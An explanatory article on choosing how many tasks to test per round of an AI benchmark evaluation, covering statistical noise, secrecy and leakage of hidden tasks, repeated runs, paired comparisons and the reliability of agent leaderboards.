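# How many tasks to test in each round of an AI evaluation: noise, secrecy and the cost of new tasks

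## What has to be decided when a test is repeated

A benchmark is a set of problems with a rule for scoring the answers, and it is the standard way to measure what an AI system can do. The evaluator chooses the problems, runs the systems and releases the results. Evaluators include university groups, nonprofits, government institutes and companies that also build models. The developer, the organisation that built the system being tested, has good reason to care about the score because customers, investors and regulators read it.

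New models arrive every few weeks, so evaluators rarely test only once. Android Developers (2026), Google's site for people who write Android apps, released its Android Bench on March 5 and added new models on April 7, May 5 and June 9. Evaluators who plan to test again have to consider what each round reveals about its problems, so they have to decide how many to use each time instead of using every one they have.

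### One round

A task is one unit of testing that yields a score. The pool is all the tasks an evaluator can draw on. A round is one occasion when the evaluator tests systems and releases results, and k is the number of tasks used in that round.

In the simplest design, the evaluator draws k tasks at random from the pool and gives the same tasks to every system. A commercial model usually runs on the developer's own servers, and the evaluator reaches it through an API, which sends the full text of each task to those servers and returns an answer. The evaluator scores the answers and releases one average per system, separate scores by subject, or the tasks and answers too. Developers study the results, change how they train, and have new models ready for the next round.

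Truong, Wang and colleagues model this loop as a mathematical game in *Strategic Evaluation*. The developer in the game sees all k tasks after each round and adds them to a running record, so its estimate of what the evaluator tests improves from round to round. The assumption that the developer sees every task fits an evaluator who publishes its tasks, but is pessimistic for one with firm confidentiality agreements.

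Developers can also learn from much less information. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates forty rounds in which developers never see how much weight a benchmark puts on reasoning, coding, safety and other skills. Each developer starts with a rough guess based on the benchmark's stated scope, then corrects it after every round by comparing the score it expected with the score it got. This rule is built into the simulation, not observed in real companies, but it shows how a score alone can give developers information about the weights.

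### What pushes k up and what pushes it down

Testing more tasks in each round makes the score less noisy. Some tasks are easier for a system than others, and a small sample can by chance include too many easy or too many hard ones. A larger sample is usually more balanced, so the standard error (the typical distance between the measured score and the score an unlimited supply of similar tasks would give) shrinks as the number of tasks, k, grows. A noisy score can lead a buyer to pick the weaker system, or a developer to believe that a useless change in training helped.

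Secrecy mostly favours using few tasks, because testing a task exposes it. Exams for people have a milder version of this problem. The College Board, which runs the SAT entrance exam for American universities, keeps its live questions confidential, and a student can remember only so much of the exam. Truong, Wang and colleagues' *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* points out that every API call sends the complete question to the company running the model. The company may log it. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs the ARC-AGI series of reasoning tests, requires model providers to agree to keep none of the data, but still acknowledges that "limited leakage over time" is possible. Limiting exposure is one of its stated reasons for not testing every model.

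Acquisition cost, the money and work needed to obtain, check and install a new task, limits how fast an evaluator can replace tasks it has exposed. If new tasks were free, an evaluator could write k of them each month, use them once and throw them away, and much of the conflict between noise and secrecy would disappear. For ARC-AGI-3, a set of hundreds of small interactive games, a team of human designers made every game by hand, according to ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

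Checking tasks can take as much work as writing them. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 software repairs from real open-source projects. To select them, three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems, making about 5,000 reviews in all. Yet OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of the company's models had not solved consistently, and 59.4% of them had material defects in their tests or descriptions. Those were the problems most likely to be broken, so the rate for the whole set is probably lower. But OpenAI later estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, the benchmark it had recommended as a replacement, were also broken. An evaluator who needs 50 sound tasks a month may therefore have to commission many more than 50.

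### A question or a whole dataset

The word "task" has two common meanings. Harbor is a software framework for testing AI agents, which are systems that use tools to carry out assignments. Meridian Labs' *Task Format* describes a Harbor task as a single assignment, with its instructions, a working environment and a script that checks the result. In Inspect, the framework of the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a task defines a complete evaluation. UK AISI's *Tasks* lists its parts as a dataset, a procedure for getting answers and a scorer. Meridian Labs' software converts each Harbor task into an Inspect "sample" and a whole Harbor dataset into an Inspect "task", so SWE-bench Verified counts as 500 tasks in Harbor but one in Inspect.

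Research papers also use the word "task" inconsistently. In the *LiveBench* benchmark, a task is a group of questions. Its maintainers add and update questions every month and release new tasks separately. In the game in *Strategic Evaluation*, a task can be a single prompt or an average over an entire dataset.

A sensible number of tasks depends heavily on whether a task is a single question or a whole dataset. One question usually gives only a pass or a fail, so a handful of questions provides little information. A dataset gives an average over perhaps hundreds of questions, so a dozen datasets can make a respectable suite, though the results can still mislead. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026), which ranks learning algorithms on pairs of an environment and a dataset, includes three subsets of 12, 10 and 12 pairs that each favour a different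 algorithm. The researchers chose those subsets to demonstrate this problem, so they show how much a ranking can change, not how much it usually does. When the researchers drew subsets at random, larger ones agreed better with the full ranking.

The supply of new datasets and the supply of new questions differ even more than their noise does. HELM, Stanford University's broad suite of language-model tests, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, or about four a year, by the count in *Strategic Evaluation*. Other researchers were producing hundreds a year. An evaluator who wanted five new datasets every month would need about 15 times HELM's pace, but in some subjects could write five new questions in an afternoon.

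### Three kinds of leakage

Leakage is anything a developer learns about a hidden test. It takes three forms, and k does not affect them all in the same way.

The best-known problem is contamination, in which test items or their answers enter a model's training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports a direct check on four publicly available base models, which have had only the first, general stage of training. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing past its answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out other questions from the same test, with their correct answers, although none of these had been in its input. In total it reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, including a typing error in one of the reference solutions. When the researchers marked every reproduced item as wrong, its average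 score over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.17 to 68.55, and it dropped from first of the four models to last. That correction is harsh, since the model might have been able to solve some of those items without having seen them, but its word-for-word recitation leaves little doubt that the questions were in its training data. Raising k increases the number of tasks that can leak.

Released scores can also reveal facts about a hidden set when nobody has seen its items. If a developer submits many slightly different models and keeps whichever changes raise the score, the developer accumulates both real improvements and changes that only happen to suit the questions in the hidden set. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, explain that the usual statistical guarantees no longer apply directly once the choice of model depends on earlier results from the same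 test. They leave open how often ordinary development runs into serious trouble this way, but the opportunity exists. By 2024, according to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), the ARC Prize organisers had reported about 10,000 scores against the same 100 private tasks, and they acknowledged a risk of overfitting.

When information about the tasks leaks through the scores, a larger k helps. An average over many tasks reveals less about any one of them, and a large hidden set can withstand more rounds of scoring than a small one. The rule that secrecy favours few tasks therefore applies to exposure of the tasks themselves, and can reverse for leaks through scores.

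In the remaining kind of leakage, developers learn what type of task the evaluator uses. A developer who knows that a benchmark consists of multiple-choice science questions, for example, can prepare a model for them without seeing the real ones. Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026), in *Leaderboard Incentives*, call this training on the test task and distinguish it from contamination. They argue that it need not involve cheating, because leaderboards reward high rank and preparation raises a model's rank.

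Preparing a model for one test can raise its score on that test while lowering its scores on others. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), researchers selected training data to match each of ten benchmarks in turn. Each selection gave the best or joint-best result on the benchmark it targeted. Selecting for Winogrande, a test of language understanding, also helped on a related language test but lowered scores on tests of knowledge.

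Replacing every item each month with another of the same type deals with contamination, but the developer still knows what type to expect. A large k adds to that knowledge, because every task a developer sees is further evidence of what the evaluator tends to ask.

It is often hard to tell from a score which kind of leakage has occurred. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also reports a test of the model Kimi K3.1 Pro on 89 familiar coding tasks and on altered versions of them. Its success rate was 83.8% on the originals and 68.0% on the altered versions. The researchers take the drop as a sign of training aimed at the benchmark, but a model that had memorised some of the original tasks could show a similar drop.

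### An evaluator with 400 tasks

Suppose an evaluator has a private pool of 400 tasks and uses it to test AI systems every month through their developers' APIs. Each task is one question or one agent assignment, which a system passes or fails, and the evaluator publishes each system's average score. A pool of this size is ordinary. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), ARC-AGI-2 has 120 tasks that have been sent through commercial APIs and another 120 that the organisers keep fully private.

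Setting k at 5 protects secrecy well but makes the scores nearly useless. After a year, developers have seen at most 60 of the 400 tasks, and the evaluator could continue for 80 months without repeating one. But a system that would pass 240 of the 400, or 60%, scores exactly 60% on five random tasks in about a third of months, lower in about another third, and higher in the rest. The same unchanged model could score 80% in May and 40% in June. Comparisons between systems are also unreliable. If a better system would pass 280 of the 400, and the two systems' successes are unrelated, the better one scores higher in only about half of the months. They tie in a quarter, and the worse system scores higher in the remaining quarter. Real systems tend to fail the same tasks, which makes comparisons somewhat steadier than this, but not steady enough for choosing a product.

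In a round of five tasks, the scores can also reveal a surprising amount. Each task is worth 20 percentage points, so a developer who enters several variants of a model in the same round can see at once when a small change has flipped one answer.

With k at 400, a single task moves the score by a quarter of a point, and the score no longer depends on which tasks were drawn. The remaining uncertainty comes from a system's variation between runs and from the pool, which is only a sample of the work people might want done. The first month's result is the best this evaluator can produce. By the end of that month, however, every developer tested has received every task, so no unseen tasks remain for the second month. If a score then rises by eight points, the evaluator cannot tell from the score alone whether the model has improved or had already been exposed to the tasks.

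SWE-bench Verified is an extreme version of this case because all 500 of its tasks were fixed and public from the start. Over six months, the best published score rose from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI then tested models from three companies, including its own, and stopped reporting the score after finding that every model could reproduce the original human-written fix or exact details of the problem text for some tasks.

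How far the evaluator can raise k above 5 depends on how quickly it can replace tasks. ARC Prize brings out a new version of its test roughly once a year. LiveBench replaces its whole question set every six months, according to UK AISI's *LiveBench* page. For a pool of 400 tasks, those rates work out to about 33 and 67 new tasks a month. An evaluator could therefore test 33 or 67 tasks in each monthly round and retire every task after one use. Testing all 400 each month would expose tasks six to twelve times as fast as new ones came in. Whether 33 or 67 tasks give a score worth publishing depends on how quickly noise falls as k grows.

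## How noise falls as tasks are added

An evaluator who tests 33 or 67 tasks a month needs to know the standard error of each month's score. A task here is one question or one agent assignment.

Let σ be the standard deviation of a system's scores from task to task. If the evaluator draws k tasks independently, their variances add, so the total of the k scores has variance k·σ². The average is the total divided by k, and dividing a quantity by k divides its variance by k². That leaves a variance of σ²/k, and the standard error is the square root:

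standard error = σ / √k

When tasks are pass/fail and the system passes a share p of them, σ equals √(p(1 − p)). It reaches its maximum of 0.5 at a pass rate of 50%. The standard error is then 5 percentage points with 100 tasks, 2.5 points with 400 and 1 point with 2,500, so halving the noise takes four times as many tasks. A 95% confidence interval usually extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, so a score of 50% on 100 tasks is compatible with true pass rates from about 40% to 60%.

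In the earlier example, the system would pass 60% of the 400 tasks in the pool. The standard error of its monthly score is about 22 points with 5 tasks, 8.5 with 33 and 6 with 67. Going from 5 tasks to 33 lowers the standard error by more than 13 points, while adding another 34 lowers it by only 2.5.

### The score on this pool, or skill on tasks like these

The formula σ/√k treats the supply of tasks as endless. A real pool has some number N of tasks, and an evaluator who draws k of them without replacement learns about a growing share of the whole. Each easy task drawn leaves the rest of the pool slightly harder, which gives any two drawn scores a small negative covariance of −σ²/(N − 1). Including that covariance in the calculation changes the variance of the average to:

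(σ²/k) · (N − k)/(N − 1)

With 400 tasks in the pool and a 60% pass rate, the correction lowers the standard error from 8.5 to 8.2 percentage points when a round tests 33 tasks, from 6.0 to 5.5 for 67 tasks, from 3.5 to 2.5 for 200, and from 2.4 to zero for all 400.

Whether to apply the correction depends on what the score is meant to describe. NIST's *New Report*, which introduces guidance that the US standards agency published in February 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on a fixed set of questions, while generalized accuracy is performance on the wider population of similar questions. The correction applies to benchmark accuracy, so it suits an evaluator who runs 67 tasks to estimate the score on all 400. A buyer who wants to know how a system will handle next year's work needs the uncorrected figure, even if the evaluator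 has tested the entire pool. The choice can change a conclusion. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, NIST notes that some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

The correction also disappears when an evaluator compares two monthly rounds that use different tasks from the same pool. If May's tasks were easy, the tasks left for June are slightly harder, so the errors in the two scores tend to have opposite signs. The variance of the change is (2σ²/k) · N/(N − 1), which is practically 2σ²/k. For an unchanged model with a 60% pass rate, the monthly change has a standard error of 12 points with 33 tasks and 8.5 points with 67, so chance alone could easily produce an eight-point rise in either case.

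### Asking for the same answer again

The finite-pool correction accounts only for noise from choosing tasks. Scores also vary because a language model usually picks its words partly at random, so it can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next.

Much current practice in separating the two sources goes back to Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, who brought standard methods from survey and experiment design to language-model testing. Miller treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from an unseen population, and splits the score on each question into two parts. One is the average the model would get if it answered that question endlessly. The other is the random deviation of a particular answer from that average. The variance of the whole score is then:

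(question variance + answer variance) / k

Question variance measures how much the model's long-run success differs from question to question. Answer variance measures how much its answers to the same question vary. Averaging R answers to each question divides answer variance by R but does not change question variance.

Miller gives an example in which success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The variance between questions is then 1/12, and the average variance between answers to the same question is 1/6. They add up to 1/4, the variance of a pass/fail task with a 50% pass rate. Averaging R answers per question multiplies the total variance by (1 + 2/R)/3. Two answers cut it by a third, four by half and six by five-ninths. Unlimited answers would cut it by two-thirds, so 100 questions could at best be as informative as 300 questions answered once.

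Asking the system the same task more than once is useful to an evaluator with a private pool, because it reduces the noise in the system's answers without exposing new tasks. It doesn't reduce question variance, which comes from the choice of tasks. If this month's draw has too many easy tasks, repeating them only measures more precisely how well the system does on an easy draw.

Repetition helps more when answer variance is a larger share of the total, and measured shares differ a great deal. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times each on 99 recent programming problems. On average, 80% of the problems gave the same result on all five runs, so there was little run-to-run variation to average away. In the median model, answer variance made up only about a quarter of the total. Unlimited repetition would have narrowed that model's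 confidence interval by 14%, and that of the most variable model by 23%. With the median model's share, repeating 33 tasks without limit gives about the same precision as testing 44 tasks once.

Agents appear to vary more between runs. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, ten times for each combination of model, settings and scaffold (the software that gives the model its tools). The best and worst runs of the same combination differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. One agent averaged 34.4%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. The total standard error for 500 pass/fail tasks at that pass rate is 2.1 points, so variance between runs made up about half of the total variance. For another agent, which averaged 63.5%, the share was about a quarter. Both shares are rough estimates because each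 is based on only ten runs.

Two sets of questions with the same average score can also differ in how much noise comes from inconsistent answers to the same question and how much comes from differences between questions. NIST compares two parts of a reasoning benchmark, one with word problems about small tables and one that asks whether logical arguments are valid. Models averaged roughly 83% on both. They were more consistent on each table problem, but their success varied more from one table problem to the next. Repeated answers would therefore help more with the logical arguments, and extra questions would help more with the tables.

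Miller advises against lowering a model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choices are, to remove answer variance. In his example of true/false questions with evenly spread success probabilities, a temperature of zero turns every probability above one half into certain success and every other into certain failure. This eliminates answer variance but triples question variance from 1/12 to 1/4, and repeating the same questions cannot reduce it. In practice, a temperature of zero may not even make results consistent, since Bjarnason and colleagues still found standard deviations above 1.5 points between some agents' runs at that setting.

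An evaluator who collects several answers to each task should not count them as separate tasks, because answers to the same task resemble each other. Zhou and colleagues examined five answers to each of 99 problems. They found that treating all 495 answers as independent made intervals about half as wide as they should have been for a claim about new problems, and about twice as wide as they should have been for a claim about those 99 problems alone.

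They also worked out R, the best number of answers to collect per task, when new tasks cost money. It is the square root of the product of two ratios: answer variance to question variance, and the cost of a task to the cost of an answer. On their benchmark, repetition becomes worthwhile once a new task costs more than about 3.5 answers. An evaluator who counts lost secrecy as part of a task's cost has reason to repeat more, but the limit on how much repetition can reduce noise stays the same.

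### Tasks that come in families

The formula σ/√k also assumes that tasks are independent, but many benchmarks contain groups of related ones. DROP, a reading test, asks 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. A model that misunderstands a passage is likely to miss several of its questions. When Miller grouped the questions by passage, the standard error was 1.34 points, compared with 0.44 when he treated every question as independent. DROP's questions therefore carried about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. Grouping related questions nearly doubled the standard error for MGSM, which contains 250 mathematics problems translated into several languages, but raised it by only 10% for RACE-H, another reading test.

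A standard formula from survey research predicts how much variance increases when tasks come in families. If each family contributes v tasks, and c is the correlation between scores within a family, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (v − 1)·c compared with the same number of independent tasks. Families add no variance when c is zero, but if c is one, testing extra tasks from the same family does not reduce the variance at all.

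Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested how the number of templates affects noise on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems made by filling templates with different details. Qiu kept the number of problems at 100 and reduced the number of templates. With 100 templates, the standard deviation of one model's score between draws was 2.7 points. It rose to 3.9 with 50 templates, 6.6 with 20 and 9.2 with 10. The correlation within a template was about 0.74, so 100 problems from ten templates, with ten variants of each, were worth about 13 independent problems. Increasing the variants of each template from five to ten lowered the noise by only about 2%.

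These results suggest that an evaluator who stocks a private pool with variants, which are cheap to make, should count templates rather than variants when choosing k. Similarity between tasks adds less noise in software repair. SWE-bench Verified takes its 500 tasks from 12 code repositories, and the correlation within a repository was only about 0.04. Taking 40 tasks from two repositories instead of choosing them at random raised the standard deviation from 7.1 points to 9.0.

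The finite-pool correction matters for families too, because a benchmark may have only a dozen families and a round may use most of them. Qiu estimated scores on fixed pools, where the correction applies. Without it, predictions of the extra noise were off by 13 to 21% on GSM-Symbolic and 25 to 35% on SWE-bench Verified.

An evaluator who tests in rounds can estimate c from earlier results, which helps because a round with very few families contains almost no information about how much families differ. On the ten-template version of GSM-Symbolic, ordinary 95% intervals contained the right score only 51% of the time. Resampling whole templates from the same round raised that to 85%. Widening the ordinary intervals instead, using a correlation Qiu had estimated from other questions, raised it to about 93%.

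### Comparing two systems on the same tasks

Readers of a leaderboard mostly want to know which system is better. Giving both systems the same tasks makes that comparison less noisy, because a difficult draw lowers both scores and much of its effect cancels in the difference. If each system gets a different random set, the difference contains the noise from both scores. Miller recommends analysing task-by-task differences whenever possible. The variance of a difference is the sum of the two systems' variances minus twice their covariance, so sharing tasks reduces noise more when the systems tend to fail the same ones. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a summary of Miller's work, reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between leading models' question scores.

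The required number of tasks follows from two conventional choices. To limit false alarms to 5%, the evaluator announces a difference only if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For a real gap to clear that bar 80% of the time (80% power), it must lie a further 0.84 standard errors above it. The gap must therefore equal about 2.80 standard errors. Squaring 2.80 gives about 7.85, and Miller's formula becomes:

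k = 7.85 × (V + A₁/R + A₂/R) / gap²

V is the question variance of the difference between the two systems. A₁ and A₂ are their answer variances, and R is the number of answers each system gives per task.

In his worked example, Miller looks for a gap of 3 points, sets V at 1/9 and assumes no answer variance. This gives 969 tasks, from which he concludes that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions. He derives 1/9 from two systems whose scores each have variance 1/12 and a correlation of 0.5, but those figures actually give a V of 1/12 and 727 tasks. 969 would be correct for a correlation of one third, which is within the range Anthropic reports.

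Leaving out answer variance matters much more. Including it raises the number of tasks required from 969 to about 3,900, with V at 1/9, one pass/fail answer per task, and Miller's earlier value of 1/6 for each system's answer variance. Collecting several answers per task can offset part of this increase. In another of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, collecting ten answers per question from each system instead of one lowers the smallest reliably detectable gap from 13.2 points to 7.5.

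The number of tasks needed is simpler to calculate for pass/fail tasks with one answer each. Only tasks that one system solves and the other fails can separate the two. The variance of the per-task difference in score is the share of such tasks minus the square of the gap, and the square hardly matters when the gap is small. If such tasks make up a fifth of the total, detecting a gap of 3 points takes 7.85 × 0.2 / 0.03², or about 1,740 tasks. Detecting a gap of 10 points takes about 157, or about 149 if the square is included.

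The table applies the same calculation to other values of k. The middle column is for a single system with a 50% pass rate, and the right-hand column assumes that the two systems disagree on one task in five.

| Tasks per round (k) | Standard error of one score | Gap detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 67 | 6.1 points | 15 points |
| 100 | 5.0 points | 12.5 points |
| 157 | 4.0 points | 10 points |
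| 400 | 2.5 points | 6.3 points |
| 1,740 | 1.2 points | 3 points |
| 2,500 | 1.0 point | 2.5 points |

With 33 tasks, the approximation is no longer accurate. Even if one system won every task on which the two differed, and so had a real lead of 20 points, its lead would be statistically significant on a standard exact test in only about two-thirds of rounds.

It is realistic to expect two systems to disagree on one task in five. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the variance of the difference is usually close to p(1 − p), the variance of one system's score. That comes to 0.20 for systems that pass about 72% of tasks and 0.25 for systems that pass half. An evaluator can also estimate the rate by counting disagreements in an earlier round.

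Without pairing, two systems near 50% would each need about 4,360 tasks to detect a 3-point gap. Pairing gives a similar saving on real leaderboards. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) examined 40 pairs of models and found that an unpaired comparison needed a median of 2.15 times as many questions as a paired one. Kotawala also warns about a common shortcut meant to adjust for pairing, which takes the sample size that several standard calculators give for unpaired groups and multiplies it by one minus the correlation. In an example with pass rates of 65% and 60%, the shortcut gives 515 tasks when the correct number is 1,028.

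Pairing takes extra work when the evaluator draws new tasks every month. A model tested in June and a rival tested in May have faced different tasks, so a comparison of their published scores is unpaired. The evaluator can restore the pairing by running the May model again on June's tasks. The rerun takes computing time and shows the new tasks to another developer, but without it the evaluator would need more than twice as many tasks for the same precision.

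Repeated answers are often more useful in a paired comparison than in a single score. When two systems face the same tasks, much of the question noise cancels, but the answer noise of both systems remains. This is why Wang finds that answer noise usually exceeds question noise in paired comparisons, while Zhou and colleagues find the opposite for single scores. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, Wang puts the smallest significant difference between typical models at about 11 points for an unpaired comparison. Pairing lowers it to 8 points, and averaging repeated answers as well lowers it to between 2 and 4. Which kind of noise is larger also depends on temperature. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, question noise dominated at a temperature of 0.2 and answer noise at 0.8, though total noise was similar.

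Repeated runs on a fixed set of tasks can detect very small differences between two agents. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports a power analysis by Bjarnason and colleagues, which found that detecting a 2-point gain takes about 9 runs of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks and detecting a 1-point gain takes about 36. The analysis accounts only for run-to-run noise, so a gain detected this way applies to these 500 tasks, and a different 500 might favour the other agent.

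Large benchmarks can also be too small to detect the differences shown on their leaderboards. MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, has 12,032 questions. Kotawala found that four of the nine score gaps between adjacent models in its top ten were too small for a benchmark of that size to detect with 80% power. Accounting for the grouping of questions by subject raised the number to six.

### Error bars for small rounds

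Intervals of 1.96 standard errors assume that the average score follows a bell curve. The central limit theorem justifies this for averages of many independent scores, but the curve fits badly when there are few tasks. A system that passes all 20 tasks has an estimated standard error of zero, so its interval is the single point 100%. A system that passes three of five tasks gets an interval from 17% to 103%.

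Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue against using these intervals for tests with fewer than a few hundred tasks. They simulated 80,000 evaluations of 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions with known true pass rates, then checked how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. With 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals did so only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they did so even less often. Bootstrap intervals, which are computed by resampling the observed results, also fell short of 95%.

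For a single score, they recommend either of two replacements. The Wilson interval uses the standard error implied by each candidate pass rate instead of the observed score. The Bayesian interval starts by treating all pass rates as equally likely and updates on the results. After S passes in k tasks, the pass rate has a Beta(1 + S, 1 + k − S) distribution, and the interval is the middle 95% of it. For 20 passes out of 20, both methods give a range from about 84% to 100%. For three out of five, the Wilson interval runs from 23% to 88%.

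The simulations somewhat favoured the Bayesian method, because they drew true pass rates from the same uniform distribution it assumes. When Bowyer and colleagues drew them from other distributions, the method's intervals were sometimes too wide but generally did no worse than the usual intervals. They also extend the method to related questions and paired comparisons, where simple alternatives were harder to find.

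They give no exact number of tasks below which the usual method fails. Wang considers it acceptable from about 100 questions, and coverage of 92.5% instead of 95% is a modest error at that size. But the better intervals take only a line or two of code, so an evaluator with small rounds has little reason not to use them. These intervals describe the uncertainty correctly but don't reduce it. A system that passes 20 of 33 tasks gets a Wilson interval from 44% to 75%, and one that passes 40 of 67 gets 48% to 71%.

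## How many tasks a comparison of AI agents needs

Agent benchmarks rarely have enough tasks to detect small differences between systems. A task here is one assignment that an agent passes or fails. Detecting a 3-point difference between two systems takes about 1,740 tasks if their results differ on one task in five, but many agent benchmarks have between 50 and 500.

Each task is also expensive to run, because an agent may call its model dozens of times and needs a working environment. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, collected costs from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a Princeton University project that tests agents under the same conditions. One run of 50 software repairs cost a median of $163, or $3.26 per task, and the most expensive system cost $32 per task. At those prices, 1,740 tasks would cost about $5,700 for a typical system and $55,700 for the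 most expensive one. Evaluators therefore tend to start from the number of tasks they can afford, and then have to work out what conclusions that many tasks can support.

### Ranking systems and ranking models

An agent combines a model with a scaffold. A company choosing a product wants to know which complete agent works best, while a researcher may want to know which model is more capable, whatever scaffold it runs in. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) shows that a benchmark can be good for comparing complete agents but bad for comparing the models in them, and that adding tasks may not help.

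Hardy and colleagues use generalizability theory, a method from educational testing that divides the variation in scores by source. They work with the log-odds of passing a task, log(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 at a pass rate of 50% and about 1.1 at 75%. The log-odds depend on how hard the task is, how good the model is and how good the scaffold is. Combinations of these also matter, since a model may do unusually well on one task or in one scaffold. Hardy and colleagues use the results to estimate the variance of each source.

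If every model faces the same tasks in the same scaffolds, a hard task lowers all of them and a good scaffold raises all of them, so neither changes the ranking. Only the combinations involving a model can change it. With k tasks and s scaffolds, the reliability of a model ranking is:

reliability = V(model) / [V(model) + V(model × task)/k + V(model × scaffold)/s + V(rest)/(k·s)]

V(model) is the variance between models that persists across tasks and scaffolds. V(model × task) measures how much models differ in which tasks suit them, and V(model × scaffold) measures how much they differ in which scaffolds suit them. V(rest) covers chance variation and effects specific to one combination of model, task and scaffold. Reliability ranges from 0 to 1 and equals the squared correlation between the measured results and the results from unlimited tasks and scaffolds.

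As k grows, the two terms divided by k shrink to nothing, but the scaffold term stays:

reliability with unlimited tasks = V(model) / [V(model) + V(model × scaffold)/s]

This is below 1 whenever some models suit the tested scaffolds better than others do. If a model owes part of its lead to a good match with one scaffold, adding tasks gives a more precise estimate of that lead but no information about how the model would do in another scaffold. When comparing complete systems, a good match counts as signal because it is part of what the buyer gets. Every remaining error term is then divided by k, so reliability approaches 1 as k grows.

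Hardy and colleagues analysed 22 benchmarks. Nine came from HAL, with 29,923 task attempts by 54 models in 13 scaffolds. They used the other 13, from a collection of difficult agent tasks called the Harbor Index, only to check the results for pooled benchmarks. On the nine HAL benchmarks, reliability was 0.935 to 0.994 for complete systems, but only 0.148 to 0.841 for underlying models. The table shows five of these nine benchmarks.

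| Benchmark | Tasks | Systems | Models | Models, unlimited tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard (reproducing research results) | 45 | 0.972 | 0.841 | 0.892 |
| tau-bench Airline (customer service) | 50 | 0.944 | 0.572 | 0.669 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini (software repair) | 50 | 0.993 | 0.543 | 0.552 |
| GAIA (general assistance) | 165 | 0.990 | 0.318 | 0.325 |
| Online-Mind2Web (using live websites) | 300 | 0.974 | 0.148 | 0.153 |

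The largest gain from unlimited tasks was 0.097, on tau-bench Airline. Online-Mind2Web had the most tasks of the five benchmarks and the least reliable model ranking.

By the earlier calculation for paired comparisons, a round of 50 tasks reliably detects only gaps of about 18 points or more. The reliability figures for systems are high despite this because reliability compares noise with the spread of the whole field, from the weakest system to the strongest. The figures for models are rough, because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds. Hardy and colleagues estimate how well two scaffolds agree on the order of the models, and for Online-Mind2Web the 95% interval runs from 0.004 to 0.577. Reliability also falls when the competing models are similar, so a benchmark that ranked last year's models well may do worse with this year's.

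### More benchmarks or more scaffolds

A ranking meant to cover agent work in general has another source of error, because a model may be unusually good at one benchmark. Hardy and colleagues account for this by adding two variance terms. They divide the model × benchmark variance by the number of benchmarks, and the model × benchmark × scaffold variance by the number of benchmarks times the number of scaffolds.

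Hardy and colleagues' pooled estimates allow a rough calculation of how reliable a general model ranking would be. With 54 tasks from one benchmark and one scaffold, reliability is about 0.44. Doubling the tasks to 108 raises it to 0.45, and unlimited tasks would raise it to 0.46. Running the original 54 tasks in a second scaffold as well gives 0.53, while taking six tasks from each of nine benchmarks, with one scaffold, gives about 0.69. Hardy and colleagues' own projection, which carries the uncertainty in the variances through the calculation, is a rise from about 0.44 to 0.75 for the same number of tasks. Adding a second scaffold suits an evaluator with a private pool because it improves the ranking without using up new tasks.

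Spreading tasks over benchmarks also saves money. All the HAL runs together cost more than $47,000, while Hardy and colleagues estimate that 14 tasks per benchmark, or 126 in total, would give a reliability of about 0.71 for $8,144. When they drew random subsets of tasks from the finished results, the top model matched the full ranking's top model in 64% of draws with five tasks per benchmark, 83% with 15 and 99% with 30.

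These gains depend on the added benchmarks being about as informative as the others and costing nothing extra to set up. CORE-Bench Hard separated models much better than the other benchmarks did, and removing it reduced the pooled reliability the most. An evaluator who adds several weak benchmarks for variety should expect smaller gains.

### Replaying finished benchmarks

Huang (2026), in *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, examined how soon the result becomes clear when two complete systems are compared on one benchmark. Huang took finished public results, revealed them in many orders and checked whether a partial run would have led to the same conclusion as the full one.

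At each point, Huang's main rule resamples the tasks seen so far and declares a winner only if at most 5% of the resamples point the other way. It also requires the tasks to cover each group in the benchmark, such as each software repository, roughly in proportion to its size. If either condition fails, the comparison stays unresolved. A partial run counts as sufficient when it meets all of these targets:

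- Among comparisons where the full benchmark puts the tested system ahead, at most 5% give the wrong conclusion, and the same limit applies where it does not.
- At most 5% reach a conclusion without covering the groups.
- At most 25% remain unresolved.

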